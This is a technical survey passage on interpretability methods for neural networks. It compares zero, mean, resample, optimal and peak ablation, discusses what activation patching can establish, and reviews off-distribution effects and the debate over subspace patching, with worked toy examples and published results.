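*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves a similar result when the causal equations are also linear. It also recovers the causal graph and the unknown targets, and bounds the error for finite samples. An ablated variable adds no variation to the observations, so they vary only along the directions of the remaining variables. The datasets in which a given variable is not ablated all share only that variable's direction.

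The number of datasets again grows with $\log d$, which would be the best possible rate even if the latent variables were visible. However, Lee and colleagues also need two ordinary datasets in which the noise variance of each variable changes by a different factor. Ablating heads does not provide these, so a researcher would have to look for two suitable collections of texts.

The saving depends on using constants. For stochastic hard interventions, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, require $d$ datasets whose sets of targets are linearly independent when written as columns of zeros and ones. Suppose that three datasets resample heads 1 and 2, heads 1 and 3, and heads 2 and 3. Let $\ell_{12}$ be the log ratio of the first dataset's density to the ordinary density, and define $\ell_{13}$ and $\ell_{23}$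 in the same way. Each log ratio is a sum with one term per target, so

$$\ell_{12}+\ell_{13}-\ell_{23}=2\ell_1,$$

where $\ell_1$ is the log ratio for resampling head 1 alone. The analyst can thus reconstruct the single-target comparisons from the joint ones. With linear mixing and some further conditions, the guarantees match those for single targets: recovery up to order and scale for hard interventions, and up to mixing with ancestors for soft ones. But 144 variables still need 144 datasets, so the 24 datasets above would be far too few.

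This calculation also restricts how researchers can resample. The replacement for head 1 must have the same distribution in every dataset that targets it, which a fixed reference set ensures. The replacements for two heads must also be independent. If both come from the same reference input, as is usual when researchers patch a group of heads, they stay correlated and the log ratio no longer splits into one term per head.

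### Single edits do not predict joint ones

Researchers often use the effects of changing single attention heads to predict what happens when several change together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that these predictions can be badly wrong. The paper studies a well-known task in which GPT-2 small is given text saying that Mary and John went out together and that John then handed something over, and must predict Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

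Head outputs were replaced with values from a counterpart prompt in which no name repeats. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Whether the other 118 heads help or harm depends on the circuit, since replacing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced.

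Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the effect of a joint edit as the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more heads. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such groups, too many to measure, so predicting the effect of joint edits requires assuming that most of the interaction terms are small or follow a simple pattern.

### Which states single edits reach

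Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which interactions single-site patching can miss. Suppose site A feeds into site B, each site is described by one number, $a$ and $b$ respectively, and the network computes $b=ma+c$. Let $a_0$ be the value of $a$ in an unedited run.

If a researcher patches A, the network recomputes B, so the pair $(a,b)$ stays on the line $b=ma+c$. If the researcher patches B, A keeps its original value, so the pair stays on the line $a=a_0$. Single-site patching reaches only these two lines, which Kadu and colleagues call arms. The product

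$$g_R=(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero on both. Adding any multiple of it to a hypothesis about how the output depends on $a$ and $b$ leaves every single-site prediction unchanged.

For example, let $b=a$ and $a_0=2$, and compare the hypotheses that the output is $a+b$ and that it is $a+b+(a-2)(b-a)$. Patching A to 5 gives $(a,b)=(5,5)$, and both hypotheses predict 10. Patching B to 5 gives $(2,5)$, and both predict 7. But if the researcher patches A to 5 and B to 2 together, the first predicts 7 and the second predicts −2.

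Kadu and colleagues count the hypotheses that single-site patching cannot distinguish among polynomials of degree at most three. With two sites, such a polynomial has ten coefficients. Patching one site restricts it to a line, where it is a cubic in one variable with four coefficients. The two lines share the unedited point, so single-site patching provides $4+4-1=7$ constraints and leaves three of the ten dimensions undetermined. The same argument gives the other rows.

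| Sites | Dimensions of the cubic class | Constrained by single-site patching | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

Joint patching can determine the whole class if it combines at least four values of every site. That takes 16 combinations for two sites and 1,024 for five.

These percentages hold only when the connections are affine. If B depends on A through a normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size, the simplest interaction that single-site patching misses has degree five. If B depends on A through a softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, single-site patching misses no polynomial interaction. All these results concern idealised connections between single numbers.

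### The test on trained models

In trained models the arms are not exact lines. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks. Each run patched the attention outputs of two layers, separately and together, and summarised each output by one number. The recomputed values scattered around the fitted line, so single-site patching always gave some information about every cubic hypothesis.

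However, it was often nearly insensitive to $g_R$. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of $g_R$ was more than ten times larger on the jointly patched states than on the single-site states. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher than for 95% of random polynomials. The runs share models and prompts, and Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data. More importantly, the ratios show how detectable such an interaction would be, but not whether the networks contain one.

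To find out, they returned to the circuit for completing names. Its Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, and its S-Inhibition heads make them attend less to the repeated name. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when the researcher sets an S-Inhibition head's output to $u$ and a Name Mover's to $v$, with 0 standing for the unedited output. The test computes

$$T_C=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0),$$

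which is zero if changing the S-Inhibition head leaves the effect of the Name Mover's edit unchanged. Single-site patching provides only the last two terms. The first needs joint patching. The second needs clamping, which means editing the upstream head while holding the downstream head at its original output.

In the median run, the root mean square of $T_C$ was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, so the effect mostly carried over. The largest deviation of any single state within a run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small $T_C$ in all eight sentence templates. The stricter criterion was 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, or roughly 6.5% of its typical effect. A planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

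Single-site data could not have replaced this test. A cubic polynomial fitted to the single-site data predicted $T_C$ with a median error of 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero gave an error of 0.010.

The small contrast is consistent with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit. When they patch an upstream head alone, the downstream head recomputes its output. Even if the logit difference is the sum of the two heads' contributions, patching the first can change what the second contributes, and therefore the effect of also editing the second. Kadu and colleagues prevent this by forcing the Name Mover's output. They test how the network combines two given outputs, but not whether S-Inhibition changes the Name Mover's output.

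### A different question from recovering latent variables

The missed share of 30.0% or 71.4% is not a share of latent variables, because Kadu and colleagues choose the sites and can read $a$ and $b$ directly. They do not know the function that turns these numbers into the output. In causal representation learning, the latent variables and the mixing function are unknown, and the output need not be involved.

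Either question can be answered without the other. Suppose jointly patching the neurons $x_1$ and $x_2$ shows that the output is exactly $x_1+x_2$, which equals $2z_1$. The concepts could still be $z_1$ and $z_2$, or $z_1$ and $z_1+z_2$, because the output is the same function of the neurons in both cases. Conversely, using a theorem to recover $z_1$ and $z_2$ up to scale does not show whether later layers add or multiply them.

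### Clamping as an intervention on two variables

Clamping edits the upstream site and also replaces the equation of the downstream site. On a single prompt, the clamped output is a constant $b_0$, so the edit is $do(a=u,\,b=b_0)$. This is a special case of joint patching, $do(a=u,\,b=v)$, with $v=b_0$.

The additional target provides information. For affine connections with $m\neq0$, clamping replaces the arm $b=ma+c$ with the line $b=b_0$. For two sites, the recomputed and clamped designs each miss three of the ten cubic dimensions, but together they miss only one.

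Over many inputs, the clamped value varies. Suppose that a researcher resamples $z_1$ in the running example and holds $z_2$ at its original value for each input. The new pair is

$$z_1=2+e_1',\qquad z_2=2+e_1+e_2,$$

with covariance matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$. Resampling $z_2$ alone gives exactly the same distribution. Resampling $z_1$ without the clamp changes nothing, so all the new information comes from cutting the arrow into $z_2$. An analyst who lists $z_1$ as the only target will misread this dataset.

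Theorems for several targets do not automatically cover clamping either. If $z_1$ has two children and the researcher clamps both, the children remain correlated through the old value of $z_1$, which is no longer among the variables. The old value acts as a hidden shared cause, which Varici and colleagues' theorem for several targets does not allow.

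## How far the ablations disagree on the same component

Zero, mean, optimal and resample ablation all remove an activation's dependence on the current input, but their measured effects can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same component and task. The measured effect therefore depends on more than that removal.

Li and Janson made the most direct comparison in 2024, using GPT-2 small and the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each word position separately) one at a time. They measured each ablation's effect, which they call its loss gap, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and new predictions. They also inserted activations from the same sentence with different names.

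| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with matched counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched counterpart | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect measured by optimal ablation is 89% smaller than under zero ablation, 82% smaller than under resample ablation and 67% smaller than under mean ablation. The average effects imply reductions of 91 to 94%, so the reduction tends to be even larger for components with large effects.

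The ablations also rank components differently, which matters more to a researcher looking for the important ones. Zero ablation has a notably low rank correlation of 0.59 with the matched counterpart.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an inserted value can harm a prediction. It can delete information about the input that later layers need, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing makes the network either process the input as if it were a different one or respond to a contradictory mix of signals in a way it never did on any training input.

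One example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 1/2, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. When the inputs are equally likely, resampling inserts the other input's activation on half the runs.

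Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so Li and Janson conclude that any gap beyond the optimal ablation gap comes from spoofing. Spoofing would then account for most of the gap under the other three methods on this task. They add that the optimal gap can also include some spoofing, because every possible replacement value might pass false information to later layers.

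Resampling does more harm when the prompts differ more. The name-completion prompts use several sentence templates, so a resampled activation may come from a sentence with different words at almost every position. Li and Janson also tested prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", where the model must supply a later year. These all follow one template, and resampling has a relatively small effect on them.

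Additive noise also gives different results from a constant. In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the words for the subject of a fact with either noisy versions or a trained constant, then restored the attention outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last word. Under noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. They trained the constant to maximise recovery, which accounts for some of the higher peak. It does not account for the lower average in the middle layers, which suggests that noise makes the location of a fact look more diffuse than it is.

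### Four readings of one curve

Let $g(c)$ be the expected loss when a researcher sets the activation to $c$. Zero and mean ablation each measure one point on this curve, and optimal ablation finds its lowest point. Resampling measures the average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(h(U'))\right],$$

taken over the values that the activation has on ordinary inputs.

The activation at the toy site is 1, 2 or 6, and the rest of the network squares it. The mean squared errors are as follows.

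| Inserted value | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 438 |
| 3 (mean ablation) | 273 |
| about 3.7 (optimal ablation) | 251 |
| 1 | 411 |
| 2 | 344 |
| 6 | 750 |
| 1, 2 or 6 at random (resample ablation) | 502 |

The last figure is the average of the three above it. The numbers don't contradict each other, because they measure the effects of different interventions on one variable. A small optimal gap and a large resample gap together mean that some constant can replace the activation, but the activation's usual values do harm when used on the wrong inputs.

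If the later layers were linear and the loss were squared error, only the size of the change would matter. For an activation with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared change is

$$\sigma^2+(c-\mu)^2\ \text{ for a constant } c,\qquad 2\sigma^2\ \text{ for resampling}.$$

The mean would then be the optimal constant, resampling would do twice as much damage as mean ablation, and zero ablation would differ from mean ablation only if $\mu$ were far from 0. The results for GPT-2 small do not fit these predictions. On average, resampling did 1.4 times as much damage as mean ablation, and mean ablation did almost 12 times as much as optimal ablation. The choice of constant matters so much in GPT-2 small because the network's response, or the loss, is far from linear.

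### Scores for whole circuits

To test a proposed circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this score can depend heavily on what replaces the ablated activations. They also count inserting activations from a matched counterpart input as resample ablation.

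Miller and colleagues' most extreme case is a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Its discoverers had tested it by replacing activations outside the circuit with mean activations. When Miller and colleagues used activations from other prompts instead, the score fell to zero.

Resample ablation scores zero, which is worse than chance, because activations from another prompt push the model towards a particular different sport. A model that has lost all information about the athlete should be right about a third of the time, as happens under mean ablation. The original claim was about where the model recalls the fact, and this result does not refute it. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, both replacements destroyed performance.

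The result of a mean ablation depends on how many prompts are averaged. Earlier researchers had reported that the name-completion circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues found that this score rises with the number of prompts, and that averaging only about four reproduced the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong names. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, rather than the heads, also raised the score, to nearly 150%.

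Li and Janson searched for the best circuits under each type of ablation. Among circuits that keep 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had a loss gap 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. The circuit that researchers had found by hand also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson found had a loss gap only 29% lower. Under the other ablations, even smaller circuits had gaps 84 to 85% lower than the hand-found circuit's.

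The replacement also affects how much of a network researchers can remove. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) pruned GPT-2 small for the task of completing three-letter acronyms. With zero ablation, they could shrink it by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% of the parameters, not counting the embeddings, and accuracy was still 100%. This network kept all the MLP blocks but only two attention heads. Their method uses the ablation to choose which components to remove, so the two pruned networks contain different components.

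### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with another constant, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). The method sorts the neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant, and that moving away from this default adds noise to later layers.

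They ablated randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of two language models that predict the next word (OPT and Mistral), one that fills in missing words (RoBERTa), and an image classifier (ViT). The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after they ablated half of these neurons.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
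| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| From a random input, best version | 29.9 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 24.8 |

The three constants give similar results, as expected if most of these neurons have activations distributed roughly symmetrically around zero. The ranking of the methods also changes with the setting. With 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa ablated, zero ablation gave the highest accuracy (11.2%, against 6.4% for peak ablation), while substituting activations from random words gave the lowest loss.

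The last row overstates the harm of resampling as defined here. The inserted activations came from random characters, random words, model-generated text or, for ViT, random pixels. None of these inputs follows the distribution of the test data, so the inserted values did not follow the neurons' usual distribution.

The choice of metric can also make peak ablation look better than mean ablation. Suppose that a neuron is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the rest, so its peak is 0 and its mean is 1. Inserting the peak leaves nine inputs in ten unchanged, which is good for accuracy, but the peak's mean squared error is 10, compared with 9 for the mean. Pochinkov and colleagues did not test optimal ablation, which by Li and Janson's proof cannot have a higher expected loss than peak ablation.

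### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer experiments find little difference between zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, and arithmetic performance fell by 60.2% and 55.4%, respectively. These differences are smaller than the variation between random subsets of the test data. The paper's main experiments use zero ablation, so the comparison does not show whether a search with mean ablation would have found the same five heads.

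*Beyond Importance* (2026) compares 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall. The first layer's MLP block was the most important under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in activations from another prompt, but the size of the effects depended on the replacement.

In other cases the choice of replacement changes the result a lot. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads in reasoning models, and uses zero ablation for its main tests. A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B from May 2026 found a sharper disagreement. It measured a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one attention head in the same layer reduced the feature's activation by 57%, whereas replacing the head's output with its mean increased the activation by 7%.

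Both results can be right, because mean ablation keeps the head's average output, which may be what supports the feature. Every test sequence ended with a repeated word, so the average may also contain part of the signal for repetition, which mean ablation would leave in place. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests four replacements on the harder problem of finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when other heads in the name-completion circuit stop working. Its score is the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking heads by their individual ablation effects scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with normally distributed random values and 0.753 with the mean. A method that accounts for joint ablations scored between 0.941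 and 0.974 with all four, so for this problem the choice of replacement matters less than which heads the researcher ablates together.

### Controls matched in size

A large ablation effect may show only that the network is sensitive to any change at that site. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* tests this on image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. Mean ablation changes a block's output $x$ by $\Delta=\bar x-x$, where $\bar x$ is the mean. The control adds the entries of $\Delta$ to $x in a shuffled order, so the change has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed.

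In the smallest model, mean ablation of the most sensitive block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled change, which serves as a control, lowered it by 1.29. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the two differed by only 0.016 points. The shuffled change lowered accuracy by a similar amount even though it deletes very little information. It leaves the original output in the sum, and anyone who knew the shuffle and the mean could recover almost all of that output.

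The shuffled control sometimes does less damage than the ablation. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier with only attention, mean ablation of some layers lowered the score by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change. Ablating a single block in MambaVision does little damage, with an average drop of 0.34 points in the smallest model compared with 2.1 in DeiT-Small, which leaves less room for a difference between ablation and control. The blocks' content clearly matters when many are missing. Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered the score by 20.6 points, whereas shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8, even with the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage.

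Mean and resample ablation ranked the 12 blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but resampling did significantly more damage for seven of them and significantly less for none. The paper attributes the extra damage to the size of the change, which is about $\sqrt2$ times larger under resampling because the formula above gives $2\sigma^2$ for resampling and $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation.

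### When the ablations agree

Shuffled changes cause largely the same damage, so the near-perfect agreement in MambaVision is weak evidence of what the blocks compute. Both ablations may only show where the network is fragile.

Ablations can also agree exactly when they edit the wrong target. In the running example, zero and mean ablation of the neuron $x_2$ are the same edit, which changes both concepts.

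*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports the same conclusions under zero and mean ablation, based on five language models and six tasks. One conclusion is that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks harms the task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. The difference in accuracy between the two was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Zero and mean ablation can therefore both indicate that a set of components is important to a task even when the set isn't specific to that task.

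### Whether one replacement is best

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so a set of prompts has no single correct circuit. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, so a circuit for completing names has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over name-completion prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, because it is the same in every prompt, so the circuit only has to include the components that select the right name.

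Miller and colleagues support this with tiny transformers whose weights implement a known program. Conmy and colleagues (2023) had tested three algorithms for finding circuits on these models. The algorithms did fairly poorly, but they resampled activations while the reference circuits came from zero ablation, and two of them ablated whole components instead of connections. When Miller and colleagues resampled activations and ablated connections for both the references and the algorithms, all three algorithms recovered the reference circuits perfectly.

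Li and Janson argue instead that optimal ablation is the canonical way to measure a component's importance, because it shows how well the model could have performed without that component's information about the input. They also want a method that works for any task, whereas matched counterparts require prompts whose words line up. Even adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position.

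Their argument starts from a particular question, so it does not show that other questions are mistaken. *Thinking Sparks!*, for example, examines what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely, and zero is the natural choice for that. The optimal constant also depends on the task's inputs. If nine prompts in ten have the same answer, a constant that favours that answer will do well, and the component will seem unimportant even if it is essential for the tenth.

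Researchers could make zero a neutral value by training a network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. Li and Janson object that this produces a different network from the one under study, probably one with more redundancy, where it is harder to tell what each component does.

For the sports circuit, the choice of ablation depends on what the researcher wants to know. Replacing activations outside the circuit with constants tests whether the circuit can identify the sport by itself. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about another athlete tests whether it can also override conflicting information from the rest of the network.

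## Why off-distribution activations weaken the correspondence

An ablation that replaces one activation and keeps the others can create a combination that no input produces. Li and Janson list such contradictory signals as one reason ablations harm predictions. Depending on what is unusual about the edited activation, these signals can also undermine the comparison with causal representation learning, whose theorems assume that a single mixing function $f$ produced every dataset.

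### New combinations of familiar values

An edit may combine latent values that each occur in ordinary data but never occur together. Suppose, as before, that $z_1$ and $e_2$ are uniform between 0 and 1 and that $z_2=z_1+e_2$. Resampling $z_2$ can then pair $z_1=0.9$ with $z_2=0.1$, even though $z_2$ is never smaller than $z_1$ in ordinary data.

The premise holds if the same $f$ applies to the new pair. Ahuja and colleagues' theorems allow new combinations and use changes in which combinations are possible to identify the target. Theorems that require ordinary data to contain every combination, such as those of von Kügelgen and colleagues, do not apply here.

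### Values outside the observed range

At the toy site, the activation is 1, 2 or 6. Subtracting 3 gives −2, −1 or 3. Suppose the next layer sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This layer is linear and injective on ordinary inputs, but after the edit it is neither, because it maps both −2 and −1 to 0.

A guarantee for linear or polynomial mixing requires the mixing function $f$ to follow the same formula at the edited values. If it does, we can infer a lot about $f$ there from ordinary data, because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. Smooth functions, however, can agree on the ordinary range and differ outside it. Theorems for smooth mixing can still use the edited data, but only if $f$ remains smooth and injective at the edited values.

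### Activations outside the image of the mixing function

The premise is false if no setting of the latent variables produces the edited activations. For example, let a single standard normal latent variable $z$ determine two activations:

$$f(z)=(z,\,z^2).$$

This function is smooth and injective, and its image is a parabola. Suppose a researcher edits the second activation and keeps the first. The gap in the table is the difference between the new second activation and $z^2$, the value that would keep the point on the parabola.

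| New second activation | On the parabola | Gap below 0.1 | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | only if $z=0$ | 25% | 3 |
| 1 (mean ablation) | only if $z=1$ or $z=-1$ | 5% | 2 |
| $z'^2$, from another input (resample ablation) | only if $z'=z$ or $z'=-z$ | 13% | 4 |
| $z^2+3$ (additive ablation) | never | 0% | 9 |

Even in the first three rows, the probability of landing exactly on the parabola is zero, because $z$ has a continuous distribution.

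An analyst comparing ordinary data with zero-ablated data sees a parabola and a straight line that meet at the origin. No continuous, injective function of one variable can produce both. Two latent variables would fit, for example $w_1=z$ and the gap $w_2$, with $x=(w_1,\,w_1^2+w_2)$. But $w_2$ is 0 on every ordinary input, so the analyst would have identified a variable that changes only under ablation.

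All this assumes the concept reading. In the site reading, zeroing the second activation only creates a new combination of latent values, and the network's weights still apply to it.

In the running example, an invertible linear map mixes two latent variables into two activations. Its image is the whole plane, so every edit corresponds to some setting of the latent variables. Zeroing $x_2$ changed both concepts but kept the activations in the image. When there are more activations than latent variables, some edits move the activations outside the image. If a third neuron computes $x_3=z_1$, the image is the plane $x_3=(x_1+x_2)/2$, and zeroing only $x_2$ moves the activations off that plane unless $x_2$ was already 0.

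### How far this ranks the ablations

One advantage of resampling over zero and mean ablation is that it always inserts a value that the site takes on some input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations on a circle, whose mean lies at the centre. The paper adds that resampling avoids this problem, but this holds only for activations that the researcher replaces together. In the parabola example, the new point lies on the curve if the researcher resamples both coordinates from one input, but almost never if they resample only one.

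*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the reachable activation space as the set of complete lists of activations, across all layers, that some input produces. Values copied from one input to several sites are reachable as a group, but may be unreachable in combination with the activations that the current input produces elsewhere.

There is no general order beyond this. For a neuron that is inactive on most inputs, zero is the most common value. In the table, zero ablation comes close to the parabola most often, but mean ablation has the smallest mean squared gap. The effect of adding a vector depends on the vector's size, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that larger additions move activations further from the natural set on average.

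Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if the natural set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. Otherwise, one could build a missing combination by swapping in its values one at a time. A disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin fails this condition. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, at distance $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre.

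### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues also tested three ways of editing activations in Llama-based language models. One adds a mean-difference vector, and another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a subspace whose values researchers can swap between inputs so that the output follows a proposed algorithm.

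They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than that between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

A departure $v$ is harmless to later computation if it lies in the null space of the next weight matrix $W$, meaning $Wv=0$. Then $W(h+v)=Wh$, however far $h+v$ is from any natural activation. In the parabola example, every edit of the second activation is harmless if later layers use only the first.

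A departure can also be harmless because it does not cross a decision boundary. Suppose that an activation $b$ is 3 when another activation $a$ is high and 1 when $a$ is low, and that later layers use only the sign of $b$. Swapping $b=1$ into an input with high $a$ creates a pair of values that does not normally occur, but $b$ is still positive, so the output stays the same.

A departure is harmful to claims about the network's normal mechanism if it works through a dormant pathway, one that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four activations and two classes. The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. The network chooses A if the sum of three units is positive. One of these units computes

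$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),$$

which is 0 for all four natural activations.

The difference between the class means is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding it to $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$, and the network now chooses A. The whole score comes from the unit that was always inactive before, so the edit's success shows nothing about how the network normally recognises A.

The nearest mixture of class A activations is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$. Moving the edited activation there turns the unit off, and the score drops to 0. But this point is the mean of the two natural class A activations, and the network does not classify it as A. An average of natural activations can therefore produce an output that none of them produces.

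Harmful edits can also have side effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which depends on a context signal. With natural activations, the network outputs C only if this signal exceeds 1.25, but after the edit above, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tests only signals below 0.75 would not notice the change.

### The dispute over subspace patching

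Swapping only part of an activation can activate a dormant pathway even when both original activations are natural. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the resulting misinterpretation an interpretability illusion. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three activations, $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3=x$. The first activation has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

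When $x=1$, swapping in the third activation from an input of 5 gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as intended. Swapping along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ instead gives $(3,2,1)$, and the output is again 5. This second swap moves part of the difference in the first activation, which the output ignores, into the second activation, which is normally zero.

Natural activations lie on the line of points $(t,0,t)$, and neither edited activation does. Swapping the third activation gives a point 2.8 away from this line. The misleading edit, which uses the dormant pathway, gives a point closer to the line, 2.4 away.

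Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Swapping along a direction that DAS had learned in one MLP block reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas swapping the block's entire activation increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, the reduction was 13.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They apply the same test to the third activation of the toy network and calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5. A direction that both groups consider genuine would therefore fail the test.

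However, their calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. A proper swap along a direction uses length 1, which gives an output of 5, so the third activation passes. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes, because both directions leave the same remainder, $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$. The test still cannot tell the two directions apart in this toy network, although not for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

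They also point out that the learned direction in GPT-2 small changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share this signal, so a component that consistently shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes using the effect of swapping the whole activation as a reference, because this involves no training. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest has an opposite effect. By this approximation, swapping the rest of the MLP activation in GPT-2 small would have increased the logit difference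 by about 55%.

They attribute most of the excess in their own experiments to the training objective. In one small model that judged film reviews, DAS trained to make the target answer as likely as possible had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. A larger effect than replacing the entire input therefore does not by itself make a learned edit better evidence of a concept's location.

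### Why distance does not reveal the mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether an edit's distance from natural activations shows if it used a dormant pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off shows which edits depended on them.

On a task that requires choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at identifying edits that relied on a planted pathway. Among edits that produced the intended answer, one that relied on a planted pathway had only a 0.21 to 0.46 probability of having a higher distance than one that did not. As in the toy network, edits that used the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can activate a planted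 pathway, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one.

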